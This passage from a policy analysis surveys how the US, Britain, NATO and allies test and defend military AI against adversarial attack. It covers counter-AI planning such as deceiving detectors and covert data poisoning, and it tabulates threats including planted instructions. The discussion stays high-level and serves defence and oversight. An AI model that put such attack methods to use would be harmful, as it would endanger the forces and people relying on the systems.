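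More testers would ease this choice, and the Pentagon has gone the other way. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of new systems and reports on them to Congress. His memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier number, and ended its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that an office this small might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The services still run their own tests, so the cut did not end testing. It weakened the people who check those tests without belonging to the service that wants the system, and Directive 3000.09 relies on the same office to judge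 whether weapons have been through realistic trials against an active enemy. <br>

The strategy's metrics have a weakness that faster testing would not fix. Hegseth wants the CDAO to measure how fast models deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to distribute money mainly according to the results. An army that trusted a deceived detector would score well on usage. None of these metrics measures how long Blue takes to notice that Red has beaten a model, which mattered more than repair time in the earlier example of a monthly contest. The 30-day period starts when a company releases a product and does not restart when an enemy develops a new attack.

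The memo also treats data from two decades of American operations as an advantage no other military can match. Much of that data comes from wars against insurgents, so it is probably unreliable for predicting how a large state with its own satellites and air force would fight.

### Britain, NATO and other partners

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, came out in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that teams across the Ministry of Defence must follow throughout an AI system's life. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to AI in general and so includes decision-support software. It makes named senior officers responsible for compliance and puts into practice five principles, one of which is that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. How demanding this is depends on what a team must do to demonstrate robustness,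 since a detector that is robust on last year's images may not be robust on new ones.

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research the same month, with an initial £8.22 million. The laboratory is a partnership between ministries, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, universities and industry. It studies threats to AI across national security but has no binding authority. Its starting budget was close to the Pentagon's request for GARD in that programme's last year, which is a large commitment for a smaller country.

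NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Its members commit to six principles of responsible use, including reliability and traceability. The revised strategy calls for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluating and validating AI. This is a political commitment, since NATO cannot stop a member from fielding an untested model. The alliance has a direct interest in such testing because in 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which the US military also uses, for its own operational command. A weakness that an opponent finds in either version may well exist in the other.

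The Netherlands and Norway have contributed to this field mainly through their defence researchers, who designed the ship patterns and the poisoning detector described earlier. Their work shows what smaller states can contribute. Both groups had to improvise their image collections, so allies could help one another at little expense by sharing test data, although this would also give Red more places to steal it from.

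Australia co-signed the 2025 data guidance and works with Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones that searched for military targets together. According to the British Ministry of Defence, they retrained models in flight and exchanged them between countries. This is one of the few public demonstrations of the rapid repair that RAND recommends. However, the participants knew what the new targets were, which a force under attack would have to find out before it could retrain its models. A later trial in South Australia exposed robotic vehicles to jamming, lasers and false navigation signals, which attack a vehicle's links and sensors more than its AI models.

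In October 2024, India, a partner of these countries but not a treaty ally, published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces. Reliability and robustness come first among its five principles.

### Planning to attack an opponent's AI

Counter-AI is military activity meant to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI. States have reason to keep their plans for it secret, and much of the public material comes from individuals expressing only their own views. Official policy and funded programmes are better evidence of what a state will do.

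The January strategy has the highest standing on the American side. One of its seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation so that the United States stays ahead of opponents who use AI. Neither description covers how American forces would attack an enemy's models. Section 1535 also requires the steering committee to study how opponents may use advanced AI and to develop options for countering it.

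Funded work is harder to classify as defensive or offensive. SABER's contractors will develop counter-AI techniques and use them on American systems, but a patch that fools an American detector may also fool a Chinese one. The Army's radio decoys are further along and would work on human analysts as well as software.

The boldest proposals come from individual writers. Geist and Blumenthal propose software for planning deception campaigns, and the Lieber Institute article goes further by calling for covert data poisoning. These proposals are addressed to the government and don't show that it has accepted them.

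Chinese sources need the same sorting. Chinese military writers often divide AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and look for ways to attack each. But an essay in a military newspaper may propose an idea that the leadership never adopts. The training in disguising vehicles that Singer and Graham describe is better evidence because it takes up soldiers' time. Procurement gives another indication. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and concluded that the armed forces appeared to be buying systems to jam and blind enemy sensor networks. Such systems would deprive American AI of data, but they would also hurt a force that used no AI.

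*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese experts also doubt their own military's data, sensors and testing. Those doubts give China good reason to study how to disrupt an opponent's AI, which may be cheaper than matching it. The weaknesses these experts describe would also make China's own systems a target.

Peter Layton's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* is among the fuller public treatments of the subject. Layton applies his idea of "find and fool" to both attack and defence. Australia's defence department published the paper as one analyst's thinking, not as doctrine.

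Planning to attack AI may help defenders, because people who learn to deceive an opponent's detector also learn how someone might deceive their own. But a service that discovers a trick that works on both sides' models has to decide whether to tell its own engineers. If it does, they will patch the model, and the opponent may learn the trick from the patch through a spy or a captured drone. If it keeps the trick for use against the opponent, its own forces stay exposed. Intelligence agencies already face this dilemma with flaws in ordinary software.

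### Opponents who simply behave differently

The official measures deal unevenly with the ways a model can fail. The table shows which threats each one names or clearly covers.

| Measure | Altered objects or images | Poisoned data | Planted instructions | Changed enemy behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Yes | Not the main aim | No | No |
| SABER | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | As a countermeasure, for weapons | Not named | Not named | As adaptation, for weapons |
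| Section 1512 | Not named | Only as a supply-chain attack | Yes | Not named |
| Section 1513 | Not named | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| 2025 data guidance | No | Yes | Not the main aim | Only as data drift |

Theft, tampering and poisoning get the most attention, probably because they resemble threats that cybersecurity offices already handle. These offices can set rules such as "sign every dataset", and inspectors can check whether contractors follow them. Nobody can write an equivalent rule to stop Red from sending its field hospitals on more exercises, because doing so doesn't touch Blue's computers and isn't "unauthorized manipulation" under Section 1512.

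DARPA says that much research already addresses shifts in data, which it treats as natural wear on a model's performance, for instance from a fast-changing environment. SABER focuses on deliberate attacks on the model, which DARPA considers neglected. An enemy who adopts new tactics fits neither category well, because the change is deliberate but is not an attack on the model. Both kinds of programme can therefore miss the problem, and a red team whose job is to produce "AI attack effects" has no obvious reason to try new tactics.

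Existing bodies could take on the task. The framework that Section 1533 requires must include testing procedures, which the department has until June 2027 to write. Those procedures could require developers to report how a warning model performs when Red's habits differ from the records by a stated amount, just as they report accuracy on familiar data. For the hospital indicator, developers would recalculate the alarms as if hospitals preceded 60%, 40% and 20% of attacks, instead of the earlier 80%. An analyst could do this in an afternoon, and it would show a commander how much the model's 30% depends on Red behaving as before.

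Choosing the variations is harder. If Blue's own staff invent them, they may reproduce the Red they already imagine in Blue's exercises, and Ender's Foundry could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. Linguists, defectors and allies who have fought Red would supply better variations, but most of them work for intelligence services or foreign governments, while the AI security rules assign the work to technology and procurement officials.
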